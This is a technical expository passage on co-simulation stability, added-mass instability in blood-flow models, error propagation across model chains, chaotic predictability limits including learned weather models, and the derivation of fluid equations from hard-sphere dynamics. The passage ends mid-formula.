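Connected simulators commonly exchange data in one of two orders. In the Jacobi order, as *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* (2019) defines it, all the simulators compute the same interval in parallel and receive new inputs at the end. In the Gauss-Seidel order they take turns, so the second can use what the first has just computed. The Jacobi order has the advantage of parallel computing, but *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (2018), a tutorial, describes it as generally less accurate because no simulator knows the final value of its input, so none can interpolate.

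A mass on a spring shows how two correct simulators can fail when connected. One calculates the mass's motion exactly from the force it receives, and the other calculates the spring's force exactly from the position it receives. The mass simulator holds the force constant between exchanges. A real frictionless oscillation conserves energy, but the simulated one's energy grows by 22% per cycle when the simulators run in Gauss-Seidel order with 100 exchanges per cycle.

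The energy grows because the force is, on average, half an interval out of date. The old force slows the mass too little as it moves outward and speeds it up too much as it returns. In the Jacobi order, the spring simulator also uses an old position, which delays the force by another full interval, and the energy grows by about 80% per cycle. With 1,000 exchanges per cycle, the growth falls to 6% in the Jacobi order and 2% without the extra delay.

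Another fix is to recompute each interval until the exchanged values stop changing, which engineers call implicit coupling. Explicit, or loose, coupling computes each interval only once. If the force also changes linearly from its starting value to its final value over the interval, the false growth in this example disappears.

### When the error grows with every exchange

An algebraic loop arises when a variable depends, through other simulators, on its own value at the same instant. The survey *Co-simulation* (2017) warns that ignoring such a loop can make the error prohibitively large.

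Objects in a fluid create loops of this kind. An object of mass m_s can't accelerate without also accelerating some of the fluid around it, which resists as though the object had an extra mass m_a, the added mass. If an outside force F acts on the object, its true acceleration is F/(m_s + m_a). But the structural solver knows only m_s and the force it receives from the fluid solver, and the fluid solver needs the acceleration to calculate that force. Given a trial acceleration a, the fluid solver returns −m_a a, and the structural solver then calculates

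a_new = (F − m_a a)/m_s.

Both answers are exact for the inputs supplied. Subtracting the true acceleration from each side shows that every exchange multiplies the error by −m_a/m_s.

For example, let m_s be 1 kilogram, m_a 1.2 kilograms and F 2.2 newtons, so that the true acceleration is 1 metre per second squared. Starting from a guess of zero, the solvers produce 2.2, then −0.44, then 2.73, each further from the true acceleration than the last.

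The usual fix is relaxation, which moves only a fraction ω of the way from the old value to the new one. The error factor becomes 1 − ω(1 + m_a/m_s), which is 0.12 when ω = 0.4 and the mass ratio is 1.2.

| Exchanges | Error, ratio 0.5 | Error, ratio 1.2 | Error, ratio 1.2 with ω = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.014 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −1.73 | 0.0017 |
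| 10 | 0.001 | 6.2 | 0.0000000006 |

### Blood in an artery

Blood-flow simulations had this problem before anyone could fully explain it. Loosely coupled runs became unstable when the artery wall was too light and, more surprisingly, when the simulated section of artery was too long. In 2005, Causin, Gerbeau and Nobile explained both observations in *Added-mass effect in the design of partitioned algorithms for fluid-structure problems*, using a simplified model of a frictionless, incompressible fluid in a thin elastic tube.

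The added mass in this model depends on the pattern in which the wall moves. It is largest when the whole length of the wall bulges outward or inward together, because the fluid can make room only by flowing through the ends of the tube. For a tube of length L and radius R, filled with fluid of density ρ_f, the largest added mass per unit area of wall is ρ_f μ_max, where

μ_max = L / [π tanh(πR/L)].

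Causin and colleagues prove that a standard loosely coupled scheme is unstable, whatever the time step, if the wall's mass per unit area is below a threshold. For blood in a tube with a radius of 1 centimetre, the threshold is about 0.7 grams per square centimetre when the tube is 2 centimetres long, 3.98 when it is 6 centimetres long and 10.46 when it is 10 centimetres long. A wall 1 millimetre thick, with roughly the density of water, has only about 0.1 grams per square centimetre, about a fortieth of the threshold for the 6-centimetre tube.

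A smaller time step doesn't help because the scheme calculates the fluid's force from the wall's acceleration one step earlier. Ignoring the wall's stiffness, each step multiplies the error by −m_a/m_s, however short the step is. When m_a/m_s is 1.2, the error grows a millionfold in 76 steps, so shorter steps make it grow that much in less simulated time. In tests on the 6-centimetre tube with steps of 0.1 and 0.01 milliseconds, runs were stable with a wall of 3.98 grams per square centimetre and unstable at 3.97. The thresholds were very close to those from earlier simulations of the full nonlinear equations.

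Engineers successfully use loose coupling for aircraft, whose structures are far denser than air. A heavy but very stiff structure can still make the scheme unstable, but a shorter time step then restores stability. Someone used to modelling aircraft might therefore try a shorter time step on an artery, where it does not work.

### Remedies and what they cost

Implicit coupling with relaxation converges if the relaxation factor ω is below 2/(1 + m_a/m_s), where m_a/m_s is the ratio of added mass to structural mass for the motion with the largest ratio. For a wall of 3.0 grams per square centimetre, the theory of Causin and colleagues gives a limit of 0.86 for short time steps. Their iterations converged at 0.85 and failed at 0.87. For the realistic wall, which has a ratio of 40, the limit is about 0.05. The error in motions with little added mass then shrinks by only about 5% per iteration,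 so reducing it a thousandfold takes roughly 140 iterations, each of which runs both solvers again.

Slow convergence also makes the stopping test misleading. Programs usually stop when the last change is small, but if each iteration removes 5% of the error, the remaining error is about 20 times the last change.

Quasi-Newton acceleration converges in fewer iterations by estimating how the solvers respond to each other. In the example with a mass ratio of 1.2, an input of 0 produced 2.2 and an input of 2.2 produced −0.44. The output therefore falls by 1.2 for every unit of input, and it equals the input only at 1, the exact answer. A real interface has thousands of unknowns, so the estimate is approximate and the program refines it using earlier iterations. *A time adaptive multirate Quasi-Newton waveform iteration for coupled problems* (2025) describes preCICE, an open-source library that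 connects existing solvers and provides several versions of the method alongside simple relaxation.

Convergence does not ensure accuracy between exchanges. Older versions of the preCICE library kept only the last value from each interval. *A waveform iteration implementation for black-box multi-rate higher-order coupling* (Rodenberg and Uekermann, 2025) describes a version that passes on all the intermediate values and fits a smooth curve through them. The test case was two masses joined by springs, with a second-order solver for one and a fourth-order solver for the other. Halving the time step divides the error of a second-order method by 4 and the error of a fourth-order method by 16. When the solvers held exchanged values constant over each interval, the combination was only first-order. With the smooth curves, it was fourth-order for long exchange intervals and second-order for short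 ones, where the less accurate solver caused most of the error.

The curves also let programs exchange data less often. In a test of an elastic flap in a stream of fluid, exchanging every ten time steps instead of every step raised the number of iterations per exchange by 38%. The solvers therefore did 38% more work but waited for each other about a seventh as often. The test also showed a limit of the method. Rodenberg and Uekermann note that a second-order scheme in OpenFOAM, the fluid solver, effectively drops to first order in couplings of this kind, and fixing this would require changing the solver itself.

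Better interface conditions address the instability directly. Normally the fluid solver receives the wall's motion and returns a force. If it instead receives the force and returns the motion, the error factor becomes −m_s/m_a. This is small when a light wall moves a lot of fluid, but short ripples in the wall move very little, so their factor is very large. Causin and colleagues found that the largest usable ω fell from 0.046 to 0.014 as the mesh became three times finer, and concluded that the method was impractical.

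Badia, Nobile and Vergara (2007), in *Fluid-structure partitioned procedures based on Robin transmission conditions*, give each solver a mixture of motion and force data. In the simple example, this amounts to giving the fluid solver an estimate α of the structure's mass. The error factor is then −(m_a/m_s)(α − m_s)/(α + m_a), which is zero if the estimate is exact. With a mass ratio of 40 and an estimate 20% too high, it is about −0.19, compared with −40 for the ordinary exchange. But the method requires a fluid solver that accepts the mixed condition and enough knowledge of the structure to choose α.

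A compromise that takes less computation is to iterate only on the part of the coupling that causes the problem. *A projection algorithm for fluid–structure interaction problems with strong added-mass effect* (Fernández, Gerbeau and Grandmont, 2006) separates the added-mass effect from viscosity and the changing shape of the fluid region, and couples only the added mass implicitly.

Finally, the modeller can solve all the equations together as one system. For the simplified artery, Causin and colleagues show that a fully implicit scheme of this kind is stable at any time step. In realistic problems, the combined equations are nonlinear and may be hard to solve. The team also has to write a new program instead of using two established ones.

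### What a sealed component has to reveal

Companies often exchange simulators as sealed files, which protect the equations inside. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a free standard for such files. According to the FMI Project, version 3.0 appeared in May 2022, and 250 tools supported FMI by June 2025. The current release is 3.0.2, from November 2024.

A component is a ZIP file that contains a program and a description of its variables. For co-simulation, the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* requires the description to list the inputs and outputs, and the program to accept inputs, advance by a given interval and return outputs. The component includes its own solver, which the user can't see. The only mandatory property specific to co-simulation is an identifying name, and several features that the remedies above rely on are optional.

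| Optional feature | Consequence if it is missing |
|---|---|
| A list of which outputs depend on which inputs | The user must assume that every output depends on every input, so any two-way connection may be a loop |
| Saving and restoring the component's state | The user can't repeat an interval, which rules out implicit coupling |
| Slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs | An acceleration method has to estimate them from repeated runs |
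| Stopping early when something changes suddenly | The other components learn of the change late, or never |

An example in the specification illustrates the last row. When a simulation records a ball's height every 0.1 seconds, the record omits the moments when the ball hits the floor. A safety check that used only this record would miss every impact.

The standard doesn't include the algorithm that determines when components run and what they exchange, so users have to choose or write one. The Modelica Association acknowledges in its guide for implementers that some optional features are often critical for particular uses.

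Sealing a component also limits what anyone can prove about the connected system. Two suppliers could deliver a perfect fluid solver and a perfect structural solver, and neither description would have to state m_a or m_s. Testing the components separately would not reveal the instability, and a finite number of joint tests would not exclude it for other inputs. The suppliers could help without revealing their equations if each guaranteed a limit on how strongly its component's output responds to a change in its input. If the product of the two limits were below one, simple iteration would have to converge. In the example, this product is m_a/m_s. The optional slopes in FMI are weaker evidence, because they describe the response only at the component's present state. (A later section covers safety proofs that combine guarantees about separate components.)

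### What verified algorithms cover

Some researchers have formally verified the algorithms that run the components. In 2013, David Broman and colleagues proved for an earlier version of FMI that certain algorithms always complete each step and give the same results whatever order they call the components in. The proof assumes that there are no algebraic loops and that the components support features that were optional and, in practice, rare. In 2021, Simon Thrane Hansen and colleagues used UPPAAL, a tool that exhaustively checks models of timed systems, on algorithms that handle loops and adjust the step length. Their method checks, for example, that each component has its inputs before it advances and that components exchange values from the same moment.

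These proofs rule out real programming mistakes, but they concern the order of operations, not the numbers exchanged. An algorithm could call the fluid and structural solvers in a provably correct order, repeat each step as required, and still diverge at a mass ratio of 1.2. To rule out divergence, a verifier would need a bound on how each component responds to its inputs, which the FMI description isn't required to include.

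## How do errors grow along a chain of models and over time?

Two simulators can exchange data stably and still pass errors to each other. When one model's output becomes another's input, the receiving model magnifies or shrinks the error it gets and adds its own. This also happens inside a single simulation, because each time step starts from the result of the previous one. Small errors in individual models or time steps can therefore produce a large error in the final answer.

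### Three models in a row

Suppose model k multiplies the error it receives by a factor L_k and adds an error a_k of its own. The error after model k is then at most

e_k = L_k e_{k−1} + a_k.

If three models in a chain each add an error of 1%, and the second and third also double the error they receive, the total grows in the worst case from 1% to 3% to 7%. The first model contributes 4 of those 7 points, the second 2 and the third 1. If 1% is instead the typical size of each error and the errors are independent, they usually partly cancel. The squares of their contributions then add, giving a typical total of √(4² + 2² + 1²), or about 4.6%.

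The factors L_k matter more than the number of models. If ten models each add a 1% error and double the error they receive, the total could reach 1,023%, but if each halves the error it receives, the total stays below 2% however long the chain is. In a chain that magnifies errors, improving the first model reduces the total error most. Halving the first model's error in the three-model example lowers the typical total from 4.6% to 3%, while halving the third's lowers it only to 4.5%. For reactor steel, the chain starts with electron-level calculations, where a 10% error in an energy barrier can change the rate of atomic hops several-fold.

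A feedback loop returns part of the error to the place where it arose. If the loop multiplies an error by a gain g on each trip, the settled error satisfies e = a + ge, so

e = a/(1 − g).

With a gain of g = 0.9, a 1% error comes back as 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, for a total of 10% including the original error. If the gain is really 0.95, the total is 20%. As the climate feedback parameter approaches zero, estimates of climate sensitivity spread out for the same reason. The formula holds only when g lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the successive contributions grow, as they did in the artery with a light wall.

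### Errors with a common cause

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) divides a model's error into three parts: wrong parameter values, model-form error, and numerical error from the grid and the solver. Smyl warns that the division isn't unique, because data can often determine only some combinations of the three.

Errors in different models are rarely independent if the models share an input. Every model of the reactor wall uses the wall's temperature, so a faulty thermometer causes errors in all of them. If each pair of errors in the three-model chain has a correlation of 0.5, the typical total error rises from 4.6% to 5.9%. With full correlation, it reaches 7%.

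Shared errors can also cancel. Suppose the same fault makes the first model's output 1% too high and the other two models' outputs 1% too low. The contributions to the final error are then +4%, −2% and −1%, so the chain is wrong by only 1%. Replacing the first model with a perfect one would triple the error to 3%. Tuning a climate model can create such cancellations.

### Putting an error bar on the result

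The most direct method is Monte Carlo sampling. The modeller draws a value for each uncertain input from its probability distribution, runs the whole chain, and repeats this many times. Sampling accounts for shared inputs automatically, since every model in a run uses the same draw. But it takes many runs to estimate how likely rare outcomes are. If 3,000 runs contain no failure, the modeller can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chain fails less than about once in 1,000 runs.

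Sampling parameter values doesn't reveal model-form error. In 2001, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding a separate term for it:

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here y is a measurement made under conditions x, η is the model with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy between the best version of the model and reality, and ε is measurement noise. They represented δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that are usually smooth.

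Leaving out the discrepancy δ can make parameter estimates biased and overconfident. Suppose a pump delivers x − 0.1x² litres per second at power x, but the model is y = θx, where θ is meant to be the efficiency at low power. The true value of θ is 1. Measurements spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 2 give a best fit of 0.85, and further measurements only make the engineer more confident in that value. At x = 4 the model predicts 3.4 litres per second, while the pump delivers 2.4. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) cites a 2014 example by Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan in which leaving out the discrepancy had the same effect.

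Adding δ solves part of the problem. The engineer can fit the pump data perfectly with θ = 1 and δ = −0.1x², or equally well with θ = 0.85 and δ = 0.15x − 0.1x². *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) notes that the data generally don't determine the parameter uniquely. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) therefore advises against interpreting such parameters physically. This ambiguity is a particular problem for multi-scale models, because a modeller who uses one model's θ in another also carries over the first model's structural error.

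Predictions outside the measured range also remain unreliable. Far from the data, a standard Gaussian process returns to its average, usually zero. The two fits would then predict about 4 and 3.4 litres per second at x = 4, both too high, with wider error bars. Smyl says the field still needs methods to detect when a prediction has left the calibrated range.

If the chain is too expensive to run thousands of times, statisticians can replace each model with a fast surrogate that also reports its own uncertainty. They call these surrogates emulators, whether they replace a component or a whole model. Ming and Guillas (2019), in *Linked Gaussian Process Emulation for Systems of Computer Models using Matérn Kernels*, give formulas for joining them. For two models in a row, the variance of the result (the square of its typical error) is

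Var[μ(W)] + E[σ²(W)],

where W is the uncertain output of the upstream emulator, and μ and σ² are the downstream emulator's prediction and variance. The first term is the upstream uncertainty after the downstream model has magnified it, and the second is the downstream emulator's own. If each has a typical error of 1% and the downstream model doubles what it receives, the terms are 4 and 1. For a longer chain, the method treats the joined pair as a single emulator and links it to the next model. Knowing the separate contributions also lets the modeller spend the next expensive run on the model that adds most to the total.

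Ming and Guillas tested linked emulators on models of a fire-detection satellite's orbit, attitude control and power supply. With few training runs, the linked emulators predicted total power and solar panel area better than a single emulator of the whole system, but this advantage soon disappeared with more than 20 runs. Linking hardly helped predict total torque, because the attitude model accounted for most of the complexity. The power and attitude models also formed a feedback loop, which the method can't handle, so Ming and Guillas cut it by dropping four weakly coupled variables. That was reasonable for this satellite, but cutting a loop with a gain of 0.9 would make a 10% error look like 1%. The linked emulator's variance also covers only how well the emulators imitate the models, not how well the models match a real satellite.

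Sometimes nobody can run the whole chain because different organisations own the parts. Amaral, Allaire and Willcox (2014) present a method for this case in *A decomposition-based approach to uncertainty analysis of feed-forward multicomponent systems*. Each group analyses its own component, and the results are then combined. To do this, each group guesses a distribution for its inputs and stores its runs. Once the upstream components supply the real distribution, the analysts reweight the runs, so that a run whose input is three times as likely as the group guessed counts three times. Amaral applied this method to component models that different groups kept in different places in *A decomposition-based uncertainty quantification approach for environmental impacts of aviation technology*. Reweighting cannot help if the real inputs fall outside the guessed range, because there are no runs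 there to reweight.

### An epidemic model, and effects that no model contains

The UK government relied partly on an epidemic model called CovidSim to plan its response to COVID-19 in March and April 2020. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, examined how uncertainty in the model's 940 parameters affected its predictions. The predictions were most sensitive to 19 of the parameters, and the model magnified uncertainty in these by up to 300%. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), three parameters produced half of the variation in the predictions: the disease's latency period, the delay before an infected person self-isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

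Government policy can influence the last two, so part of the uncertainty was about what people and governments would do. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* found a similar pattern in another model that simulates individual people. Most of that model's uncertainty came from the exit strategies, such as how many people would take part, and less came from factors such as how long people stay infectious.

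Parameter uncertainty didn't explain all of CovidSim's errors. The model had a substantial bias and matched the validation data poorly, so Edeling and colleagues conclude that analysts also have to examine its structure and input scenarios.

None of these methods can propagate an effect that no component contains. If every model of the reactor wall omits corrosion, the wall won't corrode in any sampled run, whatever the parameter values. A discrepancy term can absorb corrosion that already shows up in the measurements, but it gives no basis for predicting corrosion that starts later. Modellers can also miss interactions between systems. A power grid model and a gas network model may each be accurate, but together they will miss a shared failure if neither includes the dependence of some gas compressors on electricity. Using the chain's error bar as a safety margin therefore assumes that the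 modellers left out nothing important.

### How chaos limits a forecast

Suppose someone runs the same model twice from slightly different starting states. In a chaotic system, the distance e between the runs grows exponentially on average for as long as it remains small:

e(t) = e(0) exp(λt).

The rate λ, measured over a long time, is the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting e(T) = Δ and solving for T gives the predictability horizon:

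T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/e(0)).

If errors double every two days, the growth rate λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. An initial error of 1% of the tolerance then gives a horizon of 13.3 days. Reducing the initial error tenfold adds ln(10)/λ, or 6.6 days, and another tenfold reduction adds the same amount. Each extension is harder to achieve than the last, but the formula puts no upper limit on the horizon.

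Model-form error limits how far better measurements can extend a forecast. If an error e grows at a rate λ and the model adds new error at a constant rate m, then de/dt = λe + m. The error soon grows as though a perfect model had started with an extra error of m/λ. When λ is about 0.35 per day and m is 1% per day, this extra error is 2.9%. Once the initial error is well below 2.9%, better measurements hardly extend the forecast.

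Some philosophers argue that model error is more dangerous than this. A group at the London School of Economics describes a "hawkmoth effect", in which small errors in a model's equations ruin forecasts much as small errors in the starting state do. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) replies that making the claim precise would require counterparts of the mathematical properties that define chaos. In the equation above, a small m is no worse than a small initial error. But a missing process could do much more damage, because its effect needn't stay small or constant.

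### Lorenz's finite horizon

In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some flows cannot be predicted beyond a finite time, however good the data. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* points out that this is a stronger claim than the one about chaos in his better-known 1963 paper. The 1969 claim concerns errors that start in very small eddies and spread to larger ones.

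In the standard theory of turbulence, the speed of an eddy varies as the cube root of its size, so the time it takes to turn over varies as its size to the power 2/3. An error in eddies of one size takes roughly one turnover time to spoil eddies twice as large. Each halving of size shortens this time by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. If the largest eddies turn over in a time τ, an error that starts at a vanishingly small size spoils them after

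τ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ.

Perfect data on every eddy larger than a thousandth of the largest would already give about 99% of this horizon.

The finite forecast horizon depends on how turnover time changes with eddy size. If eddies of all sizes turned over equally fast, each halving would add the same amount of time, and better data could extend the forecast indefinitely. Winds on scales of thousands of kilometres are closer to that case. For weather, the finite horizon therefore depends mainly on motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres and on how strongly they affect larger ones. Viscosity also ends the series at the smallest eddies. Below that size, tenfold better data adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast, but in air that amount is only seconds.

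### Estimates for the weather

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) summarises earlier estimates of how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather.

| Year | Method | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Extrapolating a five-day doubling time in an early global model | About two weeks |
| 2015 | Averaging an ensemble of forecasts | Up to about 23 days |
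| 2018 to 2020 | Comparing nearly identical runs of models fine enough to simulate storms | 17 days in mid-latitudes, more than 20 in the tropics |
| 2019 | Reducing today's initial errors tenfold | About 15 days in mid-latitudes |

The studies define the horizon differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. The ensemble figure is the longest partly because averaging removes unpredictable details.

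An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states, all consistent with the measurements. Forecasters often vary the closures for small-scale processes as well. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 such forecasts together. If 10 of them produce a storm, forecasters can put its probability at roughly 20%, and a wide spread indicates that the situation is hard to predict. Ensembles are much less useful for ruling out rare events. A storm with a probability of one in a thousand would be absent from all 50 forecasts about 95% of the time, even if the model were perfect. As with the aircraft codes, the spread also doesn't reflect any error that all the forecasts share.

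### Do learned weather models miss the butterfly effect?

Learned weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Several forecast at least as well as physics-based models but don't show the error growth that Lorenz described. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig made very small changes to the starting state of one such model, Pangu-Weather. Changes of every size grew at about the same rate, whereas in a physics-based model smaller changes grow faster at first.

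Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to coarse-grained training data, which omit small, fast motions. They tested the idea on a version of the Lorenz 96 equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small. One trained on the full data came close to the true exponent, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

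This also explains why a network can run the weather backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one that was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. A conventional solver quickly fails when run backwards, because friction smooths out differences as time goes forward, so reversing time magnifies every small error. A network trained on coarse data represents fewer of the small motions in which those errors grow fastest.

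Pangu-Weather comes in four versions with different time steps. As the step fell from 24 hours to 1 hour, the growth of small disturbances became more like that in physics-based models, but the length of the useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Hassanzadeh and colleagues see this as further support for their explanation. It is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, and each run adds error. They don't call the one-hour version's behaviour the real butterfly effect, because even its training data omit small-scale processes and some variables, and an hour is far longer than the time step of a physics-based weather model.

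*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensemble models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days from a single starting date. In all of them, the differences between forecasts gradually moved to larger scales, as they should. But at scales of about 400 kilometres, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the spread of ECMWF's ensemble, and its spread did not grow rapidly to close the gap. The other three models began with about as much spread at that scale as ECMWF's ensemble, which left little room for growth.

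Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from the missing growth. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, and that the real horizon may be longer than two weeks. Using a learned model called GraphCast, they adjusted the starting states of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the results matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of 61 cases, optimised over longer periods, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill until day 33.

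Finding these adjustments required knowing the future, so they show that good starting states exist for GraphCast, not that a forecaster could find them. The adjustments also partly compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Chaos may also make the fitting easier. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a small change to the starting state grows roughly a billionfold over 30 days, and an optimiser can greatly alter the forecast with small adjustments. Vonich and Hakim reply that the average adjustment looks physical, because it strengthens the tropical circulation, which independent measurements suggest the original data underestimate.

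The dispute has little effect on current forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues find that errors grow similarly in learned and physics-based models when starting errors are as large as today's. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to know what better instruments could achieve, or who takes a learned model's small spread as evidence that a tiny disturbance will stay tiny.

### What remains predictable

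Long-run statistics can remain predictable after individual forecasts fail, as they did in de Wit and colleagues' model of particles in turbulence. Climate projections rely on the same principle. But model-form error can still distort these statistics. For example, a wrong cloud scheme can shift a model's average climate.

Conservation laws survive chaos too, so the limit that a fixed total energy sets on the speed of atoms still holds when their motion is chaotic. Some chaotic systems with friction also have provable bounds on the states they can reach. Lorenz's 1963 equations are

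dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Then dV/dt is never more than 2(1,541 − V), so V falls whenever it exceeds 1,541. A trajectory that starts within 39.3 of that point therefore stays within 39.3 of it, and z never exceeds 77.3. In simulations z stays below about 50, so the bound is loose, but it holds for every such starting state and for all time. A verifier could use it to prove that z never reaches 80 without being able to predict z a month ahead. Proving that z never reaches 60 would require a tighter bound.

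Data assimilation uses new measurements to keep correcting a short forecast. If errors double every two days, they grow by 41% a day. Daily measurements that remove half of the error leave it 29% smaller than the day before. If the model also adds a fresh error of 1% each day, the error after each correction settles at about 1.7%, apart from measurement noise. The method uses an estimate of the model's own error to weigh the forecast against the measurements. As Smyl explains, too low an estimate gives the forecast too much weight, while too high an estimate causes useful information from the model to be neglected. Finding the right value from data is still a major problem.

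## Do higher levels follow from lower ones, even in principle?

Modellers put something into every coarse model by hand, such as a fitted constant, a tuned cloud parameter or a rule for an interface. These additions might only save work, or they might be needed because the higher-level law doesn't follow from the lower one. In 1900, as part of the sixth of his 23 problems, the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a proof that the laws of continuous media, such as fluids, follow from the mechanics of atoms. The strongest result so far concerns a thin gas of hard spheres.

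### From colliding spheres to a fluid

Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) start *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* with N identical spheres of diameter ε in a box one unit wide. The spheres move in straight lines and bounce off one another without losing energy. A sphere that leaves through one face of the box re-enters through the opposite one. The starting positions and velocities are random and almost independent. They want to find the law for n(t, x, v), the density at time t of spheres at position x with velocity v.

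The first step is the kinetic limit, in which the spheres become more numerous and smaller while the collision rate α stays fixed. In three dimensions α is Nε². A sphere that crosses the box sweeps out a tube with a volume of roughly ε², so it hits about α others on the way, apart from a constant factor. In this limit n obeys the Boltzmann equation,

∂n/∂t + v·∇n = α Q(n, n).

The left side describes free flight. On the right, Q adds the spheres that collisions knock into velocity v and subtracts those they knock out of it. Q multiplies the density by itself, which assumes that two spheres about to collide are statistically independent. Physicists call this assumption molecular chaos.

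Collisions can undermine the assumption, because two spheres that have collided, directly or through a chain of others, are no longer independent. If they collide again, the product gives the wrong rate. A proof has to show that such recollisions are rare enough to ignore. Oscar Lanford did this in 1975, but only for a small fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions, as Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Hard-Sphere Dynamics*, an exposition for the Bourbaki seminar in Paris. In 2024, Deng, Hani and Ma extended the result to any period over which the Boltzmann equation has a smooth solution.

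They divide time into layers and cut each tangled history of collisions into small pieces. A recollision requires a coincidence of positions and velocities, which makes the history less probable by some power of ε. But one coincidence can allow several recollisions, so the order of the cuts matters. The 2024 proof also relied on a theorem that a given number of spheres in open space can collide only a limited number of times before they fly apart. Spheres in the periodic box never fly apart for good, so the 2025 paper needed a new way of cutting.

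The second step is the hydrodynamic limit, in which α grows without bound. Collisions are then so frequent that the velocities at each place settle into a bell-shaped distribution, which depends only on the local density, mean velocity and temperature. Those three quantities obey the compressible Euler equations, the laws of a fluid without viscosity. If the gas starts nearly uniform, with disturbances of size δ = 1/α, and evolves for a time proportional to α, the disturbances obey the incompressible Navier-Stokes-Fourier equations, which include viscosity and heat conduction. Mathematicians already understood this step fairly well, but they lacked a derivation of the Boltzmann equation that remained valid through enough collisions to connect with it.

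The theorem also bears on an objection that the physicist Josef Loschmidt raised against Boltzmann in 1876. Entropy never falls under the Boltzmann equation, but the motion of the spheres is reversible. Reversing every velocity at some moment would make the spheres retrace their paths, and entropy would fall. The theorem is consistent with this because it concerns random starting states. The probability that the gas departs noticeably from the coarse prediction goes to zero in the limit, and the reversed states are among these improbable exceptions. The Boltzmann equation is therefore accurate for almost all starting states but not sound, because the spheres can behave in ways that it rules out.

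### How much of Hilbert's problem this solves

Deng and colleagues write that they complete Hilbert's program, by which they mean deriving the equations of fluid motion from Newton's laws by way of the Boltzmann equation. Others have been more reserved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *2026 Clay Research Awards* (2026) honours Deng and Hani for deriving the Boltzmann equation and credits them and Ma with having "solved part of the problem", but calls the wider question of deriving macroscopic laws from microscopic models essentially unsolved. Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026, and the citation refers specifically to "rarefied gases" (reproduced in Duong and Sumner, *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World's Top Mathematicians*, 2026).

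These descriptions differ mainly in how they define the problem. But both prizes were for the first step, and neither citation mentions the fluid equations. Bodineau and colleagues explain the 2024 proof at length and give the 2025 paper only one paragraph, describing it as a recent preprint.

The philosopher Shan Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics but makes two physical objections. One is that the gas stays dilute. The spheres fill a fraction of the box of about Nε³ = αε, which goes to zero. This fraction is about 0.001 in air and 0.7 in water, where molecules are always in contact with their neighbours. Gao concludes that the theorem yields the equations of a rescaled gas, not of a true fluid. He is right that it doesn't cover liquids, but the air around a wing is also a dilute gas, and aircraft designers routinely use the Navier-Stokes equations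 for it.

Gao's other objection is that molecular chaos fails when collisions become very frequent, which would undermine the Boltzmann equation where the second step relies on it. This would be true if α rose while the spheres stayed the same size. But in the theorem the spheres shrink fast enough that αε still tends to zero as α rises, and Gao agrees that molecular chaos holds in that case.

Bodineau and colleagues agree about liquids, describing the direct route from particles to fluids, without the assumption of low density, as far from understood. Full proofs of this route exist only for models in which the particles' motion includes random noise. Even at low density, the problem is open for molecules that act on one another at any distance, as real ones do. The requirement of smooth solutions also excludes shock waves, such as those around a supersonic aircraft.

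### The distance to a usable error bound

A verifier would need to know how far a particular gas can depart from the equations, and here the theorem gives almost nothing. It applies when

max(1, α) · max(1, A) · max(1, t) ≪ (log |log ε|)^½,

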